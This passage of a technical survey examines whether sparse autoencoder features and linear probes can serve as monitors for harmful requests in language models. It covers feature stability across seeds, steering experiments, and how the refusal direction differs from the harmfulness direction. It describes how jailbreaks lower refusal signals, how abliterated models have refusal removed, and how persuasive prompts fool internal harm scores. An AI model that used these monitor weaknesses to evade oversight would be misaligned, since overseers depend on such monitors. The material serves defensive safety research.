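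Average scores can also hide the worst entries. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, weighted each entry by its share of an SAE's total activity. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active entries, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the activity on an input. The entries with the largest shares were less interpretable than the rest and more often near-duplicates of one another. An engineer who explains an alarm by the most active entries will therefore tend to use worse labels than the average score suggests.

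### Training the same SAE twice

An SAE starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only 30% of their entries.

Studies of this kind usually count an entry as shared if the other dictionary has an entry whose direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Chance matches are very unlikely, because among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to any given direction would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14. Still, two directions 45 degrees apart could stand for different things, so Lim and colleagues also compared when the matched entries activate. With 64 or 128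 entries active at a time, the activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens.

In the largest of these studies, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, changing only the seed. On average, an entry in one SAE had a match in about 75% of the other 95. About half of the entries (52%) were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 39% of the unstable entries but only 11% of the stable ones.

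Gerasimov and colleagues also found that deleting stable entries damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than deleting unstable ones. This was true even though they deleted four unstable entries for every stable one, because unstable entries are active less often. Stability also distinguished the trained GPT-2 from a randomly initialised one, which interpretability had failed to do. On the random model, the share of stable entries collapsed, although the SAEs could still earn high interpretability scores.

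More training data makes features more stable, but it may not make all of them stable. In the GPT-2 study, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens had reconstruction close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of its entries closely matched entries in the larger run. After 50 million tokens, 29% did.

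Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the two dictionaries converge as data grow if four conditions hold. Both runs must share an objective, their samples must represent the same population, training must find a best solution, and every best solution must contain the same features, though possibly in a different order. More data can't ensure the last condition, which is called identifiability.

Stability also depends on the type of SAE and on how many entries are active at a time. In the GPT-2 study, the standard SAE, which penalizes the size of the coefficients, had almost no unstable entries (0.3%), but it explained 83% of the variance, against 89% for TopK. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and found 64% of entries stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. With 256, most of the dictionary was hardly ever active.

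Lim and colleagues could also use a single run to predict which entries would recur in others. Six simple statistics together gave an AUROC of 0.87, and the best single predictor was how close an entry's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours. Entries in crowded regions recurred more often, although the team had expected isolated directions to be more stable. An engineer could use such a predictor to flag doubtful entries without training several SAEs, though the one fitted on Pythia-70M worked on GPT-2 only after the statistics were rescaled.

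### Groups that recur when their members don't

SAEs trained with different random seeds can find the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. This can happen when many features lie in a single plane, because many different sets of directions in that plane reconstruct the activations about equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in one plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a learned direction for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing under another seed. Together, the directions learned for those 20 still covered a similar region in each run.

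Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where the unstable entries of one SAE covered nearly the same region as those of another. But the region's effective dimension, which discounts directions that the entries hardly use, was about 60% of the activation's dimension, compared with 80% for stable entries. Regions that large would overlap considerably by chance, so this is weaker evidence than the planted plane. They claim only that shared regions can produce this kind of instability, not that shared regions account for all of it.

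A more extreme case occurs in models where a few activations are enormous and point roughly the same way, so that one direction can hold up to 99.9% of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked entries by how much deleting each one worsens the model's predictions. In five of the ten models they tested, an average of 44 to 48 of the 50 most important entries had no match in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 entries chosen at random.

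Each run rebuilds the dominant direction from a different handful of entries. For example, entries pointing along (1, 1) and (1, −1) add up to (2, 0), because their sideways parts cancel. Deleting the first entry leaves the sideways part of the second uncancelled. In the four models where Delisle and Tan checked, these sideways parts accounted for 88–100% of the damage. Deleting an entry can therefore do a lot of damage even though the network doesn't use what the entry's label describes. Such damage is often cited as evidence that a feature is real in the model, but it isn't evidence of that in these cases.

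This result is consistent with the finding that stable entries carry most of the signal, since the entries that rebuild the dominant direction make up only about 1% of a dictionary. But the dominant direction distorts the usual measure of reconstruction. An SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Delisle and Tan also show that developers can correct much of the problem. When they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, depending on the model. In GPT-2, a small penalty on the size of the coefficients raised the share from 6% to 95% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. For whole dictionaries, though, the share that recurred stayed between 44% and 68% after they set the dominant direction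 aside.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries of several SAEs, kept those that recurred most often, and used them as the starting point for a new SAE, which they trained briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable entries. Some of the instability therefore comes from training, and better methods can remove it. But agreement between runs doesn't show that the shared entries are the network's own variables, since a method could produce the same error in every run.

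### Dictionary size and canonical units

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its entries. Leask and colleagues added entries from larger SAEs to smaller ones, using GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries and two for Gemma-2-2B. Adding an entry with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction, which shows that the smaller dictionary had missed something. For example, an SAE with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure", and an SAE with 768 entries had nothing like it. Adding an entry that did have a close counterpart usually made the reconstruction worse because the SAE then counted the same information twice.

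Larger dictionaries fill such gaps, but they also contain more entries that combine simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries, to describe each entry as a sum of simpler ones, about four on average. To test whether these parts made sense, they gave a language model the descriptions of an entry's parts and asked it to pick the entry from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

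Leask and colleagues conclude that a dictionary of any size is unlikely to be both complete and made of indivisible parts, and that engineers should choose the size that suits their task. The evidence against indivisible entries is partial. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the entries' directions, so the entry for Einstein may contain a good deal that "scientist" and "Germany" leave out. They also don't rule out that another method could find canonical units.

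### Selecting entries without being fooled by luck

In a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries, some will correlate with any label by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical method called knockoffs to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the selected entries. The method gives each entry a decoy that has the same correlations with the other entries but no link of its own to the label. A classifier then receives the originals and the decoys together. For entry j, the statistic is

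W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|

where β_j is the classifier's weight on the original and β̃_j its weight on the decoy. If an entry is useless, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of entries at or below −t therefore estimates how many entries reach t by luck, and the method selects every entry with W ≥ t, for the smallest t that satisfies

(1 + number of entries with W ≤ −t) / (number of entries with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

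Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active entries of an SAE for Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labeled by positive or negative sentiment. The method selected 129 of them. The formula implies that at most 11 entries fell on the negative side of the threshold.

The test detected no information about sentiment in the remaining 75% of the entries beyond what the others supplied. Enkhbayar concludes that these entries carry no signal for the task and calls them noise or spurious correlations, which goes further than the test supports. An entry that detected malware very well would fail the test too. The guarantee assumes that the decoys have the right distribution, but Enkhbayar drew them from a bell curve, which is a poor model for coefficients that are often exactly zero. The experiment used one layer and one seed.

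The same procedure, with harmfulness as the label, would be a sensible way to choose entries for an alarm. The chosen entries would correspond to something real in the world to the extent that they track the label. The procedure would not show whether a second SAE would contain the same entries or whether the network uses them.

### What an alarm can take from an unstable feature

An alarm can work well on SAE entries that training with another seed would not reproduce. Suppose one SAE has three perpendicular entries labelled "exploit code", "urgent tone" and "step-by-step instructions", and a request activates each at strength 3. A second SAE, trained with a different seed, has a single entry that points equally along all three and is labelled "hacking tutorial". Its cosine similarity with each of the three is 1/√3, or about 0.58, which is too low for the usual matching rule to count any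 of them as reproduced. The second SAE represents the same request with a single coefficient of about 5.2.

Both SAEs rebuild the same activation, (3, 3, 3). An alarm that projects the rebuilt activation onto a fixed direction gives the same score with either one, so the signal is stable although the entries are not. (Whether SAE-based alarms detect harm as well as plain probes is a separate matter, which needs detection tests.)

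The explanation attached to the alarm does depend on the seed. With the first SAE, a reviewer may see the label "urgent tone" and dismiss the alarm, while with the second, the reviewer may see "hacking tutorial" and escalate it. Both labels may be accurate, since a request for a hacking tutorial can also be urgent. But the SAE's random starting weights determined which label the reviewer saw, so the choice of label gives no evidence about how the language model represents the request.

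Stability would not make an entry's label reliable either. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) collected texts that activate a dictionary entry, had a language model write similar ones, and counted how often the new texts activated it. The test used a dictionary of about a million entries for Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 entries with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched texts don't explain these failures. Human judges found 79% of the new texts that failed to activate an entry indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

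Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity on average. One known cause is that a specific entry can activate in place of a general one. For example, an entry for mathematics doesn't activate on algebra because algebra has its own entry. Similarly, an entry labelled "harmful request" might not activate on a request for ransomware. The label describes the texts that activate the entry, so a reviewer can't conclude that a request is harmless because the entry is inactive.

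## What changing an internal direction shows about its meaning

To find out what a model does with a variable, researchers change the variable during a run, since neither an SAE entry's label nor a probe's accuracy shows this. They give the model a prompt, let it compute up to some layer, alter the activation there, and let the later layers finish as usual. The prompt, the weights and the earlier layers stay the same, so the alteration must cause any difference in the output.

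Besides steering, researchers can subtract the contribution of some SAE entries, or replace part of the activation with the same part from a run on a different prompt (patching). All these methods need controls, because a large enough push in almost any direction changes what a model writes. Researchers usually repeat the test with a random direction or random entries, and check that the output still makes sense.

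Even an effect that passes these controls is weak evidence of what the direction means. Suppose, as a simplification, that the later layers refuse a request when a·h is large, where h is the activation and a is a fixed list of weights. Adding αv to h changes a·h by α(a·v). Any direction v with a·v > 0 therefore produces refusals when α is large enough, whatever else v contains. A direction that is half "refuse" and half "write in French" would pass a test that only counts refusals.

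### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a model's internals using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one. Their example is refusal. The table follows their account, with "jailbreak" meaning a prompt written to get past a model's refusals.

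| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | People can read refusal from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks |
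| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the model, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked on that run | Whether it would work on any other prompt |

An association between an activation and a refusal can mislead because an earlier variable may influence both. For example, an early layer might detect the word "bomb" and pass that information along two routes, one that leads to the refusal and another that no later layer uses. A probe on the unused route would predict refusals well.

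Interventions can mislead too, particularly if researchers only add a direction or only remove it. Suppose either of two directions is enough to make a model refuse. Adding one produces refusals, so it looks like the mechanism. Removing it changes nothing because the other still works, so it looks irrelevant. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both ways, though they point out that even this doesn't rule out other routes to the same behaviour.

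To test a counterfactual in a neural network, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with a different activation, but it is hard to decide what else to hold fixed. If "harmful" and "urgent" normally rise together, raising "harmful" alone creates an activation that the model may never produce by itself. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching gives the same answer as a true counterfactual.

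A successful steering vector gives researchers a way to control a model's behaviour. To claim that the model represents the corresponding concept, they would also have to show that the direction works on different kinds of prompts, leaves unrelated behaviour alone, and combines predictably with other changes to the computation.

### The refusal direction

The best-known direction for controlling a model's behavior is the one for refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal in chat models. Removing it made models comply with many harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Many researchers then assumed that the direction represented the harmfulness of the request.

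Zhao and colleagues fitted a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's words and a refusal direction at the last token of the whole prompt. The two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Yet adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. Counting refusals therefore couldn't show that the directions meant different things.

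One experiment tested whether a direction means "this is harmful" or "refuse", using a task on which the two meanings predict opposite results. After a harmless request, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, the prompt asked whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model normally answers "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding a direction that means "this is harmful" should therefore change the answer to "Certainly", while adding one that means "refuse" should leave it at "No". Adding the harmfulness direction did push the answers towards "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

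The refusal direction is therefore the clearest known case of a variable that a model learned and uses but that doesn't denote what a monitor of users needs to detect. It may well denote something else, such as the model's decision to refuse. A company that used it to detect harmful requests would miss many successful jailbreaks, because some lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high.

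Zhao and colleagues built a detector on the harmfulness signal instead, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta, on prompts that had got past each of three chat models. Their detector caught 42% to 75% of the prompts that worked by persuasion, depending on the model, while Llama Guard 3 caught 0% to 18%. On jailbreaks that wrap the request in a fixed template, their detector did worse than Llama Guard 3 for one model, Qwen2 (54% against 91%). These figures come from selected groups of difficult prompts, so they don't show how many false alarms the detector would raise on ordinary traffic.

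Some persuasive prompts made the models' internal harmfulness score negative, as if the request were harmless. The harmfulness direction therefore seems to track the model's assessment of harm, which can be wrong, so a monitor that reads it will share some of the model's mistakes.

Later work supports the separation but shows that the two variables are connected. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and reported the same general structure across five model families. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied what refusal depends on in OLMo-3. He identified a small group of directions that separate moral from neutral texts, then patched larger and larger parts of that group between 42 matched pairs of requests. The model's moral judgements kept responding as he patched more, but the effect on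 refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction produced. About three quarters of the causal influence on refusal came from outside the moral directions.

On this evidence, harm is one of the causes of refusal in OLMo-3, which explains why a refusal score usually tracks harm but can fail to. Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B seemed to depend on broader moral content, and the result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive.

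Reblitz-Richardson also found that the overlap between directions is an unreliable measure at the position where the model decides whether to refuse. In all four models he tested, activations there varied in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, so unrelated directions overlap a good deal by chance. In OLMo-3, even moral directions chosen as positive controls overlapped with the other moral directions less than the random baseline did. A small overlap between refusal and morality at that position is therefore uninformative, so he relied on patching.

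### Different directions with the same effect

Models refuse for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) fitted 11 directions for different kinds of refusal, including refusals of help with crimes, questions with missing information and requests that assume the model has a body. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly at right angles. But adding any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in the kind of refusal they produced. For example, some led the model to cite a policy and others to ask for more detail.

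This could happen under the earlier simplification. Suppose that two directions each have a cosine of 0.7 with the weights a that trigger refusal, and that their remaining parts are perpendicular to each other. Their cosine with each other is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, yet each raises a·h by the same amount. Joad and colleagues used SAEs to examine the refusals and found a core of entries common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to a style or subject, which is consistent with this explanation.

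Similar steering effects are poor evidence that two directions mean the same thing. Separating the same prompts is also poor evidence, since two directions for harmful intent can do this while being nearly perpendicular. A developer who wanted an alarm for one kind of refusal would have to test separately whether activation along a direction detects that kind.

### Labels that fail under steering

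Steering can also show that an SAE entry's label is wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports that the basic results of Anthropic's 2024 work on interpretable features held up in Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 entries per layer. One entry labelled as mentions of coffee was active on texts about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

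An entry in a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", turned out to respond to the token "coff" and was active on both "coffee shop" and "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model the start of a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" where it would otherwise have written "coffin". This result agreed with the activations and contradicted the label. The entry denotes something real, a sequence of letters, and the model uses it, but an alarm for coffee built on it would also go off on text containing "coffin". Similarly, an alarm for ransomware could flag questions about kidnapping if its entry really responded to "ransom".

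In other cases the steering itself was hard to interpret:

- A mild amplification of the only tennis entry in its layer changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a stronger one produced tennis.
- An entry about coffee and health led to coffee at a steering strength of 5, to tea at 6, and to faulty grammar at 8.
- An entry labelled as pigeons and airborne topics changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, at every strength that the researchers reported.

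Such a result could mean that the label is wrong, that the entry mixes several concepts, or that the push moved the model into a state it doesn't normally reach, and the experiment doesn't show which. The researchers chose their examples by hand, so the examples show that such failures are easy to find but not how common they are.

They conclude that safety work should focus on the effects of manipulating a feature and how predictable they are, as drug regulators rely on trials without requiring a full account of how a drug works. This is close to the prediction claim, and it makes sense for people who want to control a model's output. But an alarm reads a variable without manipulating it, so the most useful test of the coffee entry for that purpose was to run it on varied texts, including some about funerals. The steering result was a second check on what the entry responds to.

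### What a probe reads and what the model uses

A probe can be accurate even if the parts of the activation it reads most strongly have little effect on the model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B, with an AUROC of 0.98. The model had instructions to answer deceptively and replied "True" or "False" to each statement.

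One ranking ordered the 16,384 entries of an SAE by how closely each entry's direction matched the probe's weights. Another ordered them by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in the entry's coefficient. Only 12 entries appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would have produced fewer than one. The study then subtracted sets of 16 entries from the activations and measured how often the model's answer flipped and how much the probe's score moved.

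| Entries subtracted | Answers that flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the probe's weights | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 6% |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Chosen by closeness and activity together | 17.6% | 40% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The simple model from earlier helps explain this. If entry i has direction dᵢ and coefficient zᵢ, subtracting it lowers the probe's score by zᵢ(w·dᵢ) and the quantity that drives the answer by about zᵢ(a·dᵢ). If w·dᵢ is large and a·dᵢ is small, subtracting the entry can change the probe's score with little effect on the answer. An entry whose coefficient is nearly always zero has little effect on either, however well its direction matches. The ranking by closeness ignores the coefficient, while the most successful method used it.

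The paper's title suggests a wider gap than the experiment found. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction does affect the model, but the entries closest to the probe failed to explain that effect. A reviewer who looks at the entries that best match the probe's weights to learn why an alarm went off could therefore be looking mostly at entries that the model hardly uses.

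The flips are also not evidence that the shared entries represent "truth". In a sample of 800 statements, subtracting the entries high on both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four the other way. The model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the subtraction pushed its answers toward "False" without making it more honest. These results come from one model, one layer and one SAE.

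### Testing reading and control separately in robots

Control engineers have long treated the ability to read a quantity and the ability to change it as independent. A car's dashboard can display the outside temperature, which the car can't change, and a heater can warm a room that has no thermometer. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements.

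One robotics paper defines a feature as observable at a layer if a single function can read its value from the activations for every input, and as controllable if a single function can change the activations so that the robot's behaviour falls within a chosen range for every input. In practice neither condition holds perfectly, so the paper reports how nearly each one does.

Linear probes on four robot-control models recovered the position of the robot's hand with an R² between 0.81 and 1.00. They predicted the robot's next movement less accurately, especially on data from real robots rather than a simulator. When the researchers shifted activations along the probes' weights, the commanded movements changed gradually and mostly in the expected order. The gripper, which is either open or closed, responded less regularly.

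They then built a controller that makes the smallest change needed to bring the probe's score s to a target value:

u = (target − s)·w / ‖w‖²

Adding u to the activation raises the score by w·u, which equals target − s, so the score reaches the target exactly. This follows from algebra and doesn't guarantee any change in what the robot does. In one test, a robot had to pick up a mug of coffee by its handle, because holding the rim would put a finger in the coffee. It used the handle in 14% of 50 attempts without the controller and 74% with it. In the remaining attempts with the controller, the robot grasped the rim even though the probe's score was in the target range. In another test, the robot had to choose a banana over a metal fork to put in a blender, and the controller raised the rate of choosing the banana from 52% to 100%.

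These results are good evidence that the directions are real in the model, but they don't establish that the mug direction denotes grasping a handle. A direction that mixed the height of the hand, its angle of approach and the position of the mug might have worked just as well, and the researchers had no need to rule that out.

### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

Researchers can also score an SAE by how well its entries support interventions, without asking whether they match the true features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) did this with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had shown that GPT-2 solves this task using three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and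 which of them comes first.

They built a supervised dictionary with one direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for "Mary" as the name that appears once is

u_Mary = (average activation over prompts where that name is Mary) − (average activation over all prompts)

To change Mary to Anna inside the model, they subtracted u_Mary from the activation and added u_Anna. They then checked whether the model predicted the same next word as it did when they patched in the activation from a real prompt about Anna. They used the supervised dictionary as the benchmark.

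An SAE may have no entry for Mary, since it could divide the information differently. Makelov and colleagues therefore edited each activation by removing one SAE entry and adding another, choosing the entries that brought the activation closest to the one from the real prompt. They also measured how much of the original activation each edit replaced, because an SAE with one entry for each whole sentence pattern could succeed by overwriting everything, which wouldn't show that it had separated the attributes.

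Standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but TopK SAEs trained on sentences of this type came close. They did better when the method chose entries by their effect than when it chose them by how well a label such as "Mary" fitted. SAEs trained on general text did worse. An SAE with randomly fixed directions also did much worse, so learning the directions in training does improve the score.

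This measure suits someone who holds the prediction claim, because an SAE can score well with entries that have no simple names. But it depends on knowing which attributes matter. Makelov and colleagues took their attributes from a detailed study of how GPT-2 handles these sentences, and they call this choice a central limitation. Nobody has a comparable list for harmful requests. A company could use its own categories, such as malware or fraud, and test whether an SAE's entries can change one into another. A good score would show that the SAE can handle the company's categories, which may not be the ones the model uses.

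### Failures in both directions

A probe can read a variable from activations that don't affect the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes vision models that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from the parts of the activations that correspond to the objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the same parts changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A search that relied on probes would have picked out the final layer and missed the middle ones.

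A probe's high accuracy at a layer doesn't mean that layer is the best place to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, a probe was informative throughout the first 16 layers, but the causal effect was concentrated in one of them.

A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one because the method may be at fault. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tests whether a readable signal for a model's final answer controls that answer. The researchers first steered at the position where the model writes its answer, where an effect should be easiest to produce, but none of 400 answers changed. They had decided beforehand that this result would make the experiment uninterpretable, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model uses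 the signal. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map perfectly recovered whether a statement was true, but small pushes along the fitted direction had no consistent effect. One of the models never told the truth to a "rival" even without steering, so the test could have detected an increase in its truthfulness but not a decrease.

A variable can also control behaviour without representing what its label describes, as the refusal direction and the "coff" entry do. Likewise, when an auditor steers a model to stop it recognising a test, the model may behave differently because the steering changed something other than test recognition.

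A system that detects harmful requests and responds to them may work best if it reads one internal direction and changes another. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the harmfulness direction was better than the refusal direction for judging requests, but in Llama 2 and Qwen2 it was much less effective at making the model refuse. A developer could read the harmfulness direction and, when its score is high, push along the refusal direction. That push would be equally effective at making the model refuse a harmless request, so the system's accuracy would depend entirely on the harmfulness score.

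## Detection tests that compare probes with named features

One can directly compare the denotation claim with the prediction claim by building two detectors for the same task and counting what each one catches. One detector uses labeled SAE latents, such as "mentions of living rooms". The other is an ordinary probe on the raw activations, whose weights need not represent anything.

### SAE entries against raw activations

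Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran this comparison on 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They gave each text to Gemma-2-9B and saved the activation at the last token. To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 entries whose average coefficients differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts, and fitted a linear classifier to those coefficients. They also tried five standard methods on the raw activations, ranging from a linear probe to a small neural network.

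A researcher who tries many SAEs and reports the best one can beat a baseline by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether an engineer would gain from having SAE probes as an extra option. For each task, they chose the method that did best on one set of held-out texts and recorded its AUROC on another set, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. An SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average AUROC.

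The researchers expected sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to help most when the training data were poor, so they cut the number of examples to as few as two, made one answer much rarer than the other, or flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage in any of these conditions.

SAE probes also did worse than plain linear probes under distribution shift, which Kantamneni and colleagues tested on eight tasks. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in French test sentences instead of English ones. The SAE entry labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English sentences but 0.64 on the French ones, because it did not activate on the French phrase. The label was accurate for the English texts but did not show that the entry depended on the language, so someone who trusted it would have expected the alarm to work in French.

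The SAE probes might instead have failed because some of their entries picked up accidental patterns in the training texts. Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank each probe's entries by relevance, then dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it. They concluded that most of the problem came from the entries themselves.

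Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that took each entry's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 tasks, SAE probes beat the last-token baseline on 19.6% of them, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that read only the last token. But the share fell to 8.7% once they added a stronger baseline, an attention probe that learns how much weight to give each token.

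SAE entries did have an advantage on one dataset with many wrong labels, a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of its labels. On the mislabelled sentences, a single SAE entry that responds to ungrammatical text matched the corrected labels more often than a linear probe did, probably because the SAE learned the entry without labels, so the mistakes couldn't distort it. Across all the sentences, though, the entry and the probe were about equally accurate.

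Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even a dictionary of a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same work, adds that some future form of SAE might still be useful for monitoring.

### Google DeepMind's failed prediction

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on a task where they thought SAEs had a good chance of helping, recognising harmful requests hidden inside unfamiliar jailbreaks. They assumed that harmful intent is a combination of a few simpler concepts, such as danger and violence, each with its own SAE entry. A probe restricted to a few entries would then have to use those concepts, while a probe on the raw activations could pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They therefore predicted that the restricted probe would do better on new kinds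 of prompts.

The probes for a chat version of Gemma 2 9B were trained on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful requests used jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts paired harmful text with an innocent task, such as counting its words. The test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training set.

The linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. No single sparse autoencoder (SAE) entry could fit the training set. A probe on about 20 SAE entries was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones, which was the opposite of the prediction. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

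Smith and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, which shows how much the information the SAE discards matters for detection. Compared with a probe on the original activations, its AUROC was about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new ones. An engineer who tested the SAE only on familiar prompts would therefore have underestimated the loss in detection performance.

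They give several possible explanations. Gemma may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe succeeds by combining many concepts. The concept may exist but be missing from the SAE's dictionary. Or the dictionary may represent accidental patterns as well as it represents real concepts, so a sparse probe would not favor the real ones. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it is stronger evidence against current SAEs than against the denotation claim. When researchers planted the features themselves and supplied the true dictionary, that dictionary helped on new combinations of features, but dictionaries learned for Pythia and Gemma brought only tiny gains on familiar texts.

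The team now expects less from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and has moved its effort elsewhere. It also concluded that linear probes, which need little compute, were good enough to start monitoring with.

More recent work supports SAEs on a different task, recognising images unlike those an image classifier was trained on. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) compared an image's SAE coefficients with the average coefficients for the class the classifier assigned to it, and flagged the image if they differed too much. On images of unfamiliar kinds, this method had an average AUROC of 0.924 with one classifier, against 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. With a second classifier, the margin was only 0.896 to 0.893.

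None of the seven was a probe trained on labelled examples, because the task assumes that nobody has examples of the unfamiliar images. The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier comparisons. It suggests that SAEs may be more useful when the thing to be detected has no labels, though the evidence comes from image classifiers, not language models.

### Harmful intent in twelve small models

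If plain probes detect harmful requests this well, it matters whether they all find the same variable. Isaac Llorente-Saguer studied this in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, using 12 models from four families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3. Each family had a base version trained only to predict text, a chat version trained to follow instructions, and an "abliterated" version, which is the chat model with the refusal direction removed from its weights. The models had between 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

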